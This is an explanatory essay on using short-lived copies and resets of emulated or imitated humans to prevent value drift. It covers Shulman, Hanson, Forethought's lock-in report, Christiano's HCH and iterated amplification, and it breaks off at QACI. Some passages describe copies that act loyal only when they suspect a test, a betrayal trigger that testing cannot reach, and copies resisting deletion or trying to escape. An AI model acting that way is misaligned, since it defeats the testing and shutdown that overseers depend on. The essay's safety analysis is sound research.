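# Short-lived copies and periodic resets as protection against value drift in imitated humans

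## What human imitations are and how their values could drift

A human imitation is software that behaves as a particular person would. Nobody has built a faithful one, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the idea for decades. It would start with that person's knowledge, habits and values, and its owner could copy it like any other file.

Some people in AI safety find human imitations attractive. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine the main arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and conclude that those arguments are flawed. A 2025 post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, hypothesizes that a running copy of someone's brain is essentially the only example of a more capable mind that would reliably share a less capable one's goals. It also raises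 the concern that, without deliberate countermeasures, the copy would tend to drift away from the person over time.

One proposed countermeasure is to make every copy short-lived. Operators could stop each copy after a fixed number of working hours, restart it repeatedly from one saved state, or divide a long job among many copies that each run only briefly. How well this would work depends on what the copies are and on what makes a person's values change.

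### Brain emulations and learned imitators

A brain emulation is a human imitation made by simulating a scanned brain. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes building one by identifying the brain's small units, such as cells or synapses, modelling how each changes state in response to its neighbours, and combining those models into a whole. The result should respond as the original brain would, even if nobody understands how that brain thinks. A learned imitator is a model trained on records of what a person does, such as writings, survey answers and choices, without examining the person's brain.

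*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between a learned imitation and an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. This missing information also matters for values, because a learned imitator could agree with the person in every recorded situation but still disagree in the first one that wasn't recorded.

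Human brain emulation is a long way off. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole adult fruit-fly brains, but as Zanichelli and colleagues report, no method has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of individual neurons and spikes, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Stanford University's new project to build a digital twin of the human brain will not solve these problems. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Some of that imaging will be functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too coarse for emulation.

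Whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly is disputed. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that Eon Systems had connected a fly's wiring map and a simple model of the neuron to a simulated body, which then behaved like a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the walking and grooming came from routines already programmed into the body, with the brain model serving as a switch, and that the wiring map was static. The second objection matters for drift because if the connections never change, the fly's experiences can't alter them. To be useful at work, an emulated person would have to learn, and would therefore have to change while running.

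Crude learned imitators exist, usually called digital twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults, along with their survey answers, and asked it to answer further questions as each person. The simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, while the people themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts matched 60.4%, barely more than the 59.3% from always picking the most common answer, so the personal detail helped. It did not help the simulations match people's choices in economic games played for real money, and such choices presumably reveal more about a person's values than a questionnaire does.

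*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test and got a worse result. It ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered over 500 questions, and compared each person with a twin built from those earlier answers. The correlation between twin and person averaged about 0.20, and twins given the full record were no more accurate than twins given only the person's demographics. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that a twin can reach a low average error without capturing anyone in particular, by staying close to how people in general answer. New questions are probably the better guide to how well a copy would do on unfamiliar work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the best evidence so far concerns recorded answers and does not follow behaviour over time. That evidence cannot show whether an imitator left running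 for months would change as the person it imitates would.

A snapshot is a saved state from which an operator can start any number of identical copies. Drift is a change in a copy's values or loyalties, away from the snapshot's, that the person copied would not endorse. An inaccurate snapshot is a different problem, because its copies are wrong from the start and restarting them cannot fix the error. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that every digital twin is wrong in some way, because no set of inputs fully captures anyone.

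### A century in a year

A copy can run at a different speed from a human, so its subjective time, the time it experiences, can differ from calendar time. If a computer runs a copy at 100 times human speed, the copy experiences a century in one calendar year, ten years in about five weeks, and a 1,000-hour project in ten hours. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* considers speeds thousands or even millions of times human speed.

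For brain emulations, this would depend on faster computers. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2021 simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that rate, simulating one hour of brain activity would take 25 days.

A faster copy can go through decades of possible change while the person copied hardly changes at all, though speed does not obviously make the copy drift more per hour lived. By the end of the year in the example, the copy has a hundred years of experience that the person never had. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* had noticed their own values change over ten years, and so expected a faster copy to diverge quickly. Hanson speculated that after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, longer than any human has lived, an emulation might go mad or gradually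 lose the ability to learn.

### What changes a person's values

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) lists what typically changes human values: age, social pressure, new information or arguments, and bodily conditions such as starvation. A copy would face some of these much more than others.

Software doesn't have to experience hunger or illness, and Karnofsky imagines copies living in environments without either. But an operator could not simply leave the body out of a brain emulation. Hanson expected that emulations that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would mostly go crazy or attempt suicide. Somebody therefore also has to simulate the body correctly and keep it stable. A learned imitator has no body, but it might well reproduce how the person behaved on bad days if the records include them.

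Age is harder to rule out as a cause of value drift. Software need not age physically, but a person at 60 differs from the same person at 20 partly because of forty years of experience, and a copy that runs for forty subjective years has that experience too. Social pressure also remains wherever the copy deals with anyone, including other copies. Isolation looks like a poor remedy, at least for an emulation, which Hanson thought would likely go crazy without some connection to the world.

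The remaining source of drift is new information and arguments. No operator can remove these without making the copy useless, because a mind has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb to act competently. As Forethought observes, human values seem to consist of a great many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no separate set of goals, so revising the rules of thumb may shift the values as well. Perfect data storage does not prevent this, because error correction only guards against corrupted bits, and here the copy changes by processing its experience properly.

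Other changes in a long-running copy are easy to mistake for drift. Suppose a railway hires a copy of an experienced safety engineer to review its signalling software, a job of about 1,000 hours. Late in a fourteen-hour day, fatigue makes the copy overlook a fault that it would have caught in the morning. Some weeks in, it stops listing minor faults because it has forgotten that the railway asked for all of them. Later it discovers that a warning sign it has relied on throughout its career means nothing on this system, and stops reporting it. This is learning, because the engineer would do the same on seeing the evidence. The copy would have drifted if it grew close to the programmers whose work it reviews and came to care more about sparing them trouble than about the passengers.

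All of these can look the same from outside, since in each case the copy reports fewer faults to the railway, but they have different remedies. Rest deals with fatigue, and a reminder deals with a forgotten instruction. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggested deleting copies after a limited time to prevent changes in their values, and treated fatigue and boredom separately, as problems that reduce productivity. Telling drift from learning is harder and needs its own test, because a copy that has changed its mind will usually think it was right to do so.

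A reset undoes all of these changes alike, because it ends the copy and starts a fresh one from the snapshot. The fresh copy has none of the first copy's tiredness or misplaced loyalty, but it also lacks the discovery about the warning sign.

### One project under three designs

Short lives can be designed in three ways, which an operator could combine. The first caps how long any copy may run. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task, while Karnofsky's temporary copies retire to a pleasant virtual life, run at a slow, cheap speed. The second restarts every copy from the same fixed snapshot, rather than from where the last copy stopped. The third splits a long task among brief copies, giving each a piece small enough to finish in its short life. The best-known version of this is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Paul Christiano's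 model of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. The examples below apply each design separately to the railway's 1,000-hour review, using made-up hours.

Suppose first that each copy of the engineer is capped at 250 hours, so four copies work in turn. Each has about six ordinary working weeks in which it could grow fond of the programmers. When the first copy stops, it remembers everything about its 250 hours, including the dead ends, a half-formed suspicion about one module, and which programmer went quiet when asked about it. The second copy remembers the engineer's whole career but has never heard of this railway. It learns about the review from the handover notes, which are any text, code or instructions that one copy leaves for the next. If reading them takes 25 hours, the three successors together spend 75 of the 1,000 hours learning what earlier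 copies already knew. By the time the last copy begins, the notes are the only record of the first 750 hours.

If the operator instead restarts the engineer from the snapshot after every ten-hour day, a hundred copies work on the review, and each remembers only its own day of it. Even if each copy after the first needs only two hours to read the notes, catching up takes 198 hours in total, nearly a fifth of the project. The last copy knows the previous 990 hours of work only from the notes. Each copy has little time to form friendships or hunches, and any hunch it can't put into words is lost when the day ends.

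Under the last design, the operator cuts the review into 200 pieces of five hours each. Many of these can run side by side, and at 100 times human speed each takes three minutes. Each copy remembers only its own piece and the instructions for it. The notes now consist of assignments and findings, and some copies must spend their five hours fitting other copies' findings together. The obvious danger is that the review will miss a fault that appears only when two modules interact, because a different copy may check each module and correctly report no problem.

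An operator can reduce the loss with a trained snapshot, which is a snapshot taken after a copy has learned a skill or the facts of a task. Suppose a copy spends 100 hours studying the signalling system and the operator then saves it. Every later copy started from that snapshot will know the system, but will also inherit any changes those 100 hours made to the engineer's values.

People who agree with most of this still disagree about what a reset achieves. It may not remove drift. A fresh copy has none of its predecessor's experiences, but it has the same character and will read up on the same job, so whatever changed the first copy's values may change the second's. Forethought accepts a version of this argument, saying that a new copy escapes any drift caused by inessential experience but that the facts it needs to judge a situation could still shift its values.

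Another dispute is whether short-lived copies can have enough expertise. Forethought holds that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently in the world. The case for short-lived copies depends on whether notes, trained snapshots and well-chosen pieces can preserve enough of what a long-serving expert would remember.

Some of the change that a reset removes may also be welcome. Forethought warns that the measures that stop drift also stop changes that come from reflection. Many people would want to keep those changes. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one participant argued that people usually endorse the way their values change over time. Another replied that this is mostly a tautology, because the people doing the endorsing already hold the new values.

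## Restarting tested copies from a saved state

The fullest case for resets is in Shulman's 2010 paper, which is mainly about superorganisms, his term for groups of related brain emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman expected such groups to outcompete emulations that cared mostly about their own survival, partly because whoever ran the group could find out what a member wanted and rely on it to keep wanting the same thing.

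An operator saves a snapshot of an emulation that seems trustworthy, starts some copies of it and tests their loyalty. Shulman suggested exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the copies pass, the operator starts fresh ones from the same snapshot and puts them to work. The operator resets each working copy after a limited time, before its experiences have had much chance to change its values.

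### Why the test results carry over

A human job candidate goes on changing after a test, and the test itself changes the candidate, who will recognise the same trick next time. Starting copies from a snapshot avoids both problems. Suppose the railway wants to know whether its copied engineer would hide a fault to protect a friend. It can stage the situation with one copy, delete that copy, and try a slightly different version on another that has no memory of the first test. The copies that later do the real review will start in exactly the same state as the tested copies, so the railway has in effect tested them too. It can also spread the cost of very thorough testing over every copy it ever starts.

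The tests only show how a copy behaves soon after it starts, in situations like the staged ones. Nobody has tested the state a copy is in after six weeks of work. Forethought gives two reasons for frequent resets: they leave a system less time to stray from its tested state, and they let testers concentrate on shorter inputs, where an input is everything that happens to the copy after it starts.

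Short inputs help testers because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the input. If each hour of the review brought one of ten kinds of event, such as a dull module, a serious fault or a plea from a programmer, a copy that lives for one hour would have ten possible histories, and testers could run all of them. A ten-hour day would have ten billion, and a 1,000-hour review would have 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. Real events don't fall into ten kinds, and even ten billion histories are too many to run, but testers have a much better chance of finding the dangerous histories for a ten-hour day than for a 1,000-hour review.

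The advantage is smaller if the testers pick histories at random. Suppose the railway has 10,000 hours for testing, enough for 1,000 ten-hour days. If nothing goes wrong in any of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such days would go wrong. But the review takes 100 days, and if each day carries a 0.3% risk, the chance of at least one bad day is about 26%. Ten full-length trial reviews would also take 10,000 hours, and if all ten succeeded, the railway could be 95% confident that the risk of a bad review was below about the same 26%.

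So the benefit of short lives must come mostly from other sources. Testers can deliberately pick out the worst days. A copy that turns disloyal on the third day is gone by the fourth, whereas a long-running copy could do damage for the rest of the review. If the railway's next job consists of similar days, the old tests still apply, while a single copy that continues into a second project has run beyond the period its tests covered.

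A disloyal copy might also behave well because it suspects a test. Forethought replies that testers at least as capable as the tested system would notice any flaw that gave the test away, and could design situations that left the system unsure whether it was being tested. This seems reasonable for human imitations, since the testers could be other copies of the same person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, so that an emulation in any unusual situation will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally, even if the situation is real.

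Testers cannot reproduce some situations. Forethought mentions very long experiences, which are impractical to simulate, though short-lived copies mostly avoid them. It also mentions things that are easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. A copy that planned to betray its employer only after seeing such factors would pass every test, however short its life. Forethought suggests supervising the system whenever it meets something recognisably unprecedented, or examining its internal workings for such a plan.

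### The separate case from productivity

Shulman also argued that resets could reduce the output lost to fatigue and boredom. People work much better at some times than at others, and not at all while asleep. An operator who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment at which it worked best, perhaps the morning after a good night's sleep, and start a copy from that moment for every short task. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and run a fresh one on the same computer. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

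For a longer job, he suggested saving a trained snapshot and having each copy of it do a short piece of the work. Forethought describes a more careful version for research and engineering. For each fact or skill that a field needs, an institution would experiment to find the smallest change that would give it to a trusted system, then test the changed system before using it.

Each argument for short lives holds without the other. The railway would get more work from copies that were always fresh, even if the engineer's values could never change. And if the engineer never tired, the railway might still want to end each copy before it became attached to the programmers.

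But the two arguments support different reset policies. Fatigue sets in within a day, while a misplaced loyalty may take weeks to form, so a railway concerned only about drift could let each copy sleep and keep working for a while. If the railway were concerned only about fatigue, it could save a new snapshot every morning from a copy that had worked the day before and slept. This would preserve everything the copy had learned, along with any changes the work had made to its values. Protection against drift therefore requires keeping the same snapshot, while productivity alone does not.

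Pursuing productivity could even make drift worse. Shulman describes giving thousands or millions of copies different training or altering their software, then using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Every new template is a somewhat different mind and needs its own tests. Resetting a worker then returns it to the latest template, which may be many generations away from the person originally scanned. Shulman warns that strong competition could push operators to adopt changes that raise output at some risk to the copies' sanity or values.

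Resetting a copy also erases its memory of what it saw, which is useful even if copies neither tire nor drift. Shulman imagined two rival states enforcing a treaty with joint teams of copies, who would inspect everything and then revert to a saved state. Each state could then admit the inspectors without fearing that the other would use what they learned to plan an attack. *The Age of Em* describes a similar use in policing, where short-lived copies search private records and report only the crimes they find.

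### From one scientist to a million-year institution

Shulman thought that operators could staff an entire army, bureaucracy or police force by copying one well-tested snapshot billions of times, and prevent ideological drift by replacing each copy after a short period of work. A government could even assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. He recognised that this might uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian regime permanent.

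Stuart Armstrong's "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein", a thought experiment from June 2011, applies resets to a single person with enormous power. Someone makes a brain emulation of a brilliant and ethical scientist, the "Gandhi-Einstein" of the title, and runs it at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. After each hour of subjective time, the emulation returns to its initial state. It can leave information for its successor only in a virtual book or library. Armstrong offered this as a toy model that seemed to avoid many of the usual difficulties with powerful AI.

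One subjective year of this scheme takes 8,760 one-hour lives, which the scientist would get through in under nine hours at 1,000 times human speed. The one-hour limit is based on the ordinary experience that a calm, thoughtful adult in a stable setting rarely changes values within an hour. Nobody can guarantee that an hour is short enough, but it gives the scientist less opportunity to change than a thousand unbroken years would. The library is probably the weaker part of the design, because it keeps growing while the time available to read it stays fixed.

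Shulman returned to resets with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in*, which asks whether advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They focus mostly on newly designed AI systems, which they expect to be easier to control than brain emulations and to arrive sooner, but they say much of the discussion could also apply to modified emulations. In their scheme, an institution stores its goals as one or more minds. When a new or high-stakes question comes up, the institution starts a mind from its original state, gives it only the information needed to judge the case, and asks it to decide.

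The way someone explains a case can sway the judge. The institution could therefore start several copies of the judge, brief them differently, and have them discuss the answer. Copies could also advise on how to brief other copies. For everyday work that needs little background, the institution could use systems tested heavily on common situations, and reset them often. If drift occurred at random, the institution could put the same question to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

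An institution that constantly reset every system could not act competently, so Forethought would keep some systems on a job long enough to understand it, while less experienced systems supervised and retested them. Resets are one part of this scheme, best suited to work that a newcomer can learn quickly.

The authors are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years because it could do so on Earth even in a completely stagnant civilisation, with no economic growth or new technology. Stagnation would also make resets much easier, since a judge restored from an old snapshot would still understand the world. A society that lasts trillions of years would at some point have to travel into space, but they think stability is more likely than not to be feasible even then, if no alien civilisation interferes. They are less sure that AI systems will keep their values than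 that an institution could store those values accurately or defend itself, and they say they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in October 2011 with a long post on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, in which he identified two arguments in the paper. The first, about evolution in general, is that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and a large system can install the same values throughout with little effort. Shulman's example of the gains was a nuclear war in which the attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population. Individuals who cared about themselves would never start such a war, but a superorganism could regard the losses as no worse than its everyday deletions. The second argument, about emulations in particular, is that testing and resets would make shared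 values unusually easy to achieve.

Hanson thought that history was evidence against the general argument. He argued that successful systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one, so a single brain is better integrated than a species, and a firm better than a nation. He also doubted that shared values were very important for coordination, since people who want exactly the same thing can still work together badly.

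He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that could sit unchanged in every part of a large system. Like Forethought, he doubted that anyone could easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it. If parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Resets avoid that work because they erase changes without anyone having to find them, but they also erase the useful adaptations.

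Hanson's main objection to resets rested on that loss. He expected much less innovation if one central emulation did all the work through brief copies. Copies that worked for a long time at different tasks would each learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. The emulation that does best on average across all tasks might be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Trained snapshots partly answer this objection, since the railway could keep one snapshot trained in signalling and another in bridges. But it would then have two minds to test, and neither would learn anything from what its copies discovered on the job.

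Hanson reasoned that making a mind even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted people to loyal teams over a long time.

He thought that contracts, property and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wanted more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay for its computer. This requires some willingness to accept an end, but probably much less than devotion to a superorganism does. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop strangers from stealing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

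In a later addition to the post, Hanson conceded that because training has an efficient scale, all the workers in many jobs might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that their similar values would help them coordinate a little better. But he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### Spurs

Hanson still expected short-lived copies to be common. *The Age of Em* calls its temporary copies spurs. An emulation makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire before the day is over, often after a task that takes one subjective hour. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* says that they last only a few hours, and Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blogger's discussion of the book, mentions working lives of a few minutes followed by a long retirement at a slower speed.

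Hanson's reason for using spurs is to save money. A spur spends all its time working and leaves the resting to the emulation that made it. The book estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns from the tasks that spurs do. People would be annoyed by a colleague who kept forgetting what they had said, so whole teams could start and end together.

In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson described an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Every day, when the plumber was ready for work, a thousand copies were made, and each did a two-hour job. All but one then ended, and that one went on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together spent almost all their hours plumbing.

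The plumber example shows that using spurs is very different from resetting to a fixed snapshot. One copy survives each day, and the next morning's copies all start from its current state. The survivor therefore lives through the whole twenty years and changes as anyone might. A spur has no time to drift far from the emulation that made it, but it inherits any drift between that emulation and the person originally scanned, which can be large.

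Hanson does expect younger emulations to replace long-lived ones, but for a different reason. Minds become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so he expects an emulation to work for perhaps a century before a slightly younger version, trained in slightly newer ways, replaces it. In 1994 he had suggested that people might invest in training only those backups saved before some critical subjective age. Restarting from such a backup restores the ability to learn, and would also undo any drift that occurred after the backup was saved, but not earlier drift.

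Hanson and Shulman agree that most copies would be short-lived. They disagree about whether the starting point should stay fixed and whether shared values are worth the drawbacks. Their disagreement probably depends on how much a worker learns on the job. An hour of routine plumbing teaches an experienced plumber very little, so ending the copy wastes almost nothing. The railway's engineer may need weeks to learn which of the usual warning signs are reliable on the new system, so Hanson's objection is much stronger in that case. Neither had evidence from real emulations, so both reasoned from economics and from how people behave.

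### What the argument takes for granted

The person copied has to be suitable in the first place. Forethought points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Resets can't prevent this, because each copy wants its own happiness from the start. The tests must also expose such problems, including any that appear only when a copy has real power or believes nobody is watching.

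The copies also have to accept being ended. An operator can stop a copy without its consent, but one that dreaded the end of its shift might work badly, try to escape, or spend its last hour persuading its successors to resist. Shulman thought that suitable people exist. Some philosophers hold that psychological similarity and continuity are what matter in survival, and someone who agrees might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, as long as a copy saved the night before carries on. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts death.

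Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third thought the person survives, slightly more than thought the person dies. As he noted, that case concerns someone's future self. A deleted worker leaves behind only sibling copies that remember none of its day, which is harder to count as survival.

In the same talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase their memory of the evening. That person could think they were about to die, or just that they would not remember this tomorrow. He predicted that emulations would take the second view, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because a competitive world would select for those who did. A critic of the book argued in Econlib (2016) that copies would comply for a bleaker reason, because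 people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves.

Even if almost every copy were willing to end, the exceptions might still matter at this scale. If one copy in a million refused, an institution that started a billion copies would face a thousand refusals. Most would presumably have no effect, but the institution would need safeguards that did not depend on the copies' consent.

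The most serious weakness is that any flaw in the snapshot appears in every copy. Suppose the railway's engineer is slightly too ready to back down when a senior manager insists a fault is harmless. In a team of a hundred different engineers, somebody would probably stand firm. A hundred copies of this engineer are all likely to back down, so a majority vote among them would not help, though it could correct an accident that happened to only one copy.

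A snapshot is easy to exploit for the same reasons it is easy to test. A dishonest manager who gets hold of it can try one argument after another on fresh copies, none of which remembers the previous attempts, and then use whatever worked on the copies doing the real review. Even without the snapshot, an argument that persuades Monday's copy will probably persuade Tuesday's. An ordinary engineer who gave way once and saw an accident follow would be unlikely to do it again. A reset copy would have to learn of the accident from the handover notes, and might not recognise its own part in it. The railway could replace the snapshot once it discovered the flaw, but someone other than the engineer would probably have to notice it.

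## Building long thought from one-day lives

A worker who restarts every morning can still contribute to a project that takes years, as long as someone can divide it into pieces that each take a day or less. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed HCH first as a thought experiment and later as the basis of a method for training AI systems.

### A tree of questions

In January 2016, Christiano defined HCH by describing Hugh, a person who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine, so asking it a question is the same as consulting a copy of Hugh. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, but admitted that it had many problems.

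Buying a house shows why this might work. A buyer with unlimited time could spend years visiting every neighbourhood in every city and comparing them on safety, price and everything else. A buyer with many copies could divide those years of work so that no copy works for long. A separate copy could check each feature of each neighbourhood, others could combine the findings, and the buyer could then choose from a shortlist.

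Suppose the railway asks its copied safety engineer whether the new signalling software is safe to use. The engineer puts three narrower questions to three copies. Each of those copies puts three questions to three more copies, which then do the same for one last round.

| Round | Copies | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Is the software safe to put into service? |
| 1 | 3 | Can it ever send two trains towards each other on one track? |
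| 2 | 9 | Can it lose count of the trains on a section? |
| 3 | 27 | What does it do if a track sensor goes silent for two seconds? |

The 27 copies in the last round read the relevant bit of code and answer without asking anyone else. The nine copies above them combine those answers and pass the results up. The engineer at the top sees only three answers. The tree uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies. In general, if each copy asks *b* questions and there are *d* rounds, the count is (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

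If each copy works for eight hours, the tree contains 320 hours of thought. A fourth round would bring it to 121 copies and 968 hours, about as long as the railway's whole review. Forty of those copies would only ask questions and combine answers, so about a third of the effort would go to coordination.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer with comments by Christiano, adds that copies can send each other pointers as well as text, so a copy that hears of a useful insight can direct others to whichever copy had it. The tree also has no fixed depth and grows until more copies would no longer change the answer. The hope is that at least some people could solve any problem that matters, given enough time and copies.

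Nobody could run such a tree for a hard problem. If each copy asks three questions, ten rounds require 88,573 copies and twenty rounds require more than five billion.

### Training a model to replace the tree

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to approximate the tree's answers without running the tree. It needs a human expert and an initially untrained AI model. The steps below run in parallel throughout training.

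1. The expert takes a question, breaks it into subquestions, sends each one to the model, and writes a final answer after seeing the replies.
2. A second model learns to predict what the expert does: which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. It can then stand in for the expert, whose time is scarce.
3. The stand-in answers a large number of new questions with the first model's help.
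4. The first model trains on those questions and answers until it can produce similar answers by itself.

At first the model's replies are useless, so it learns only what the expert can answer alone. The expert can then use the model's simple answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer too. If each question is split into three subquestions, the model in effect learns to imitate one person, then a person with three helpers, then a tree of 13 people, then the full tree of 40. Yet each stage of training only has to run one person, or the stand-in, and three calls to the latest model.

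If all goes well, the finished model behaves like an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. It does not keep the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expected it to often reach its answers by a quite different route. They counted this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole. But it also means the model has learned to imitate a hypothetical team rather than any one person.

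The method was tested on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its place after 40 shuffles, the model can break the question into two, first finding where the item is after 20 and then where an item in that position would be after 20 more. The method solved all five problems with, at worst, modestly more training steps than ordinary training on the correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break a question up, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

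The "expert" in these tests was a short program already written to divide each problem. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, explained that using a real person would have introduced complications, and that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype. The tests show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without the process failing. They don't show whether people can divide up interesting real problems, as Christiano and colleagues said.

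For real problems, the paper relies on the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The expert could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and those lead to questions about comparable projects and interest rates. Somebody also has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth compared with a spoiled view, and the model is supposed to learn such judgements from the expert while it learns the facts. The division can be inefficient as long as it produces a slightly better answer than the model would have given alone, because training can build on any improvement.

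### Why one day

Christiano's 2016 definition did not specify how long each Hugh thinks. He added the limit of about a day when he tried to turn the idea into something a machine could learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, reported the reason in a 2018 critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which also includes Christiano's replies. A learned imitator needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month.

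Examples quickly become scarce as the period of work they cover gets longer. Suppose 1,000 people agree to have all their work recorded, 250 days a year. After one year, the recordings contain 250,000 examples of a working day, but only 12,000 of a working month and none of a working decade. After ten years, there are 2.5 million days but only 1,000 decades, each of which began under conditions that are now ten years out of date. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem with the transit system. An AI could learn to predict how well a design works in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to collect.

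Yudkowsky thought that even one-day examples might take too much human work to collect. If some candidate imitators were deliberately mixing false answers with good ones, he guessed that catching them would take about 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or 56,000 working years. Christiano's best guess was a handful of samples for each bad imitator, using mathematics that nobody had yet worked out. If each sample had to last a month, the working time would be about twenty times as long under either estimate.

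None of this applies to a brain emulation, which doesn't need recordings of sample days and could presumably continue into a second day as well as the person could. Its operator would need some other reason to stop it after one day, such as fatigue or drift.

Protection from drift is a side effect of Christiano's scheme. Every copy in the tree begins as the same person on the same morning, and any change in its values is gone by the evening. But the scheme creates other risks, which grow with its size.

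*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* illustrates value drift with a person called Kim, who is very unlikely to steal for fun. Each year there is a small chance that Kim's motives change. This hardly matters over an ordinary lifetime, but if someone extended Kim's life by 10,000 years, Kim would quite probably steal at some point, and would then be more likely to steal again. The explainer describes the same problem in a large tree of copies, where each added copy is one more chance for something to go wrong. Short lives therefore replace the risk that builds up over time with one that grows with the number of copies.

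Suppose each copy of the engineer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in a way that spoils the final answer. A tree of 40 copies then fails about 4% of the time, and a tree of 88,573 copies fails almost every time. The proposed remedy is to give each subquestion to several copies and take the majority answer. With three copies per question and independent failures, the risk drops to about 0.01% for the small tree and about 23% for the large one. The large tree's risk is still high, and the remedy at least triples the work.

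A majority vote does not help against a weakness that every copy shares, such as the engineer's readiness to back down before a senior manager. The explainer proposes showing each copy as little as possible, so that it is less likely to see something that triggers such a weakness. For example, if someone asks why the Roman Empire was so successful, the copy at the top sees the question and knows that the internet exists, but never browses it. Copies at the bottom each look up one small fact. The hope is that anything that could corrupt a copy is too complicated to fit into such a small input. Forethought makes a similar case for short inputs, but here the inputs are small because the work is finely divided, as well as because each life is short.

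Resets also protect less in iterated amplification than in the ideal tree, because the model has no fixed snapshot to return to. Each stage trains a new model on answers that the previous model helped write. If a slight distortion enters at one stage, the next model may learn it as part of the correct answer, and starting a fresh copy of that model won't remove it. Christiano's safeguard is to have the person and several copies of the current model together check each new model, which should be weaker than the whole group. This works only if a group can reliably oversee a model stronger than any of its members.

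### The same day, asked again

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed another scheme, called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), that is also built on a short stretch of one person's time. A person receives a large file of random data, which Leake calls the question, thinks for a day, and sends back a file, the answer. A powerful AI starts up only after that, with a goal that depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different.

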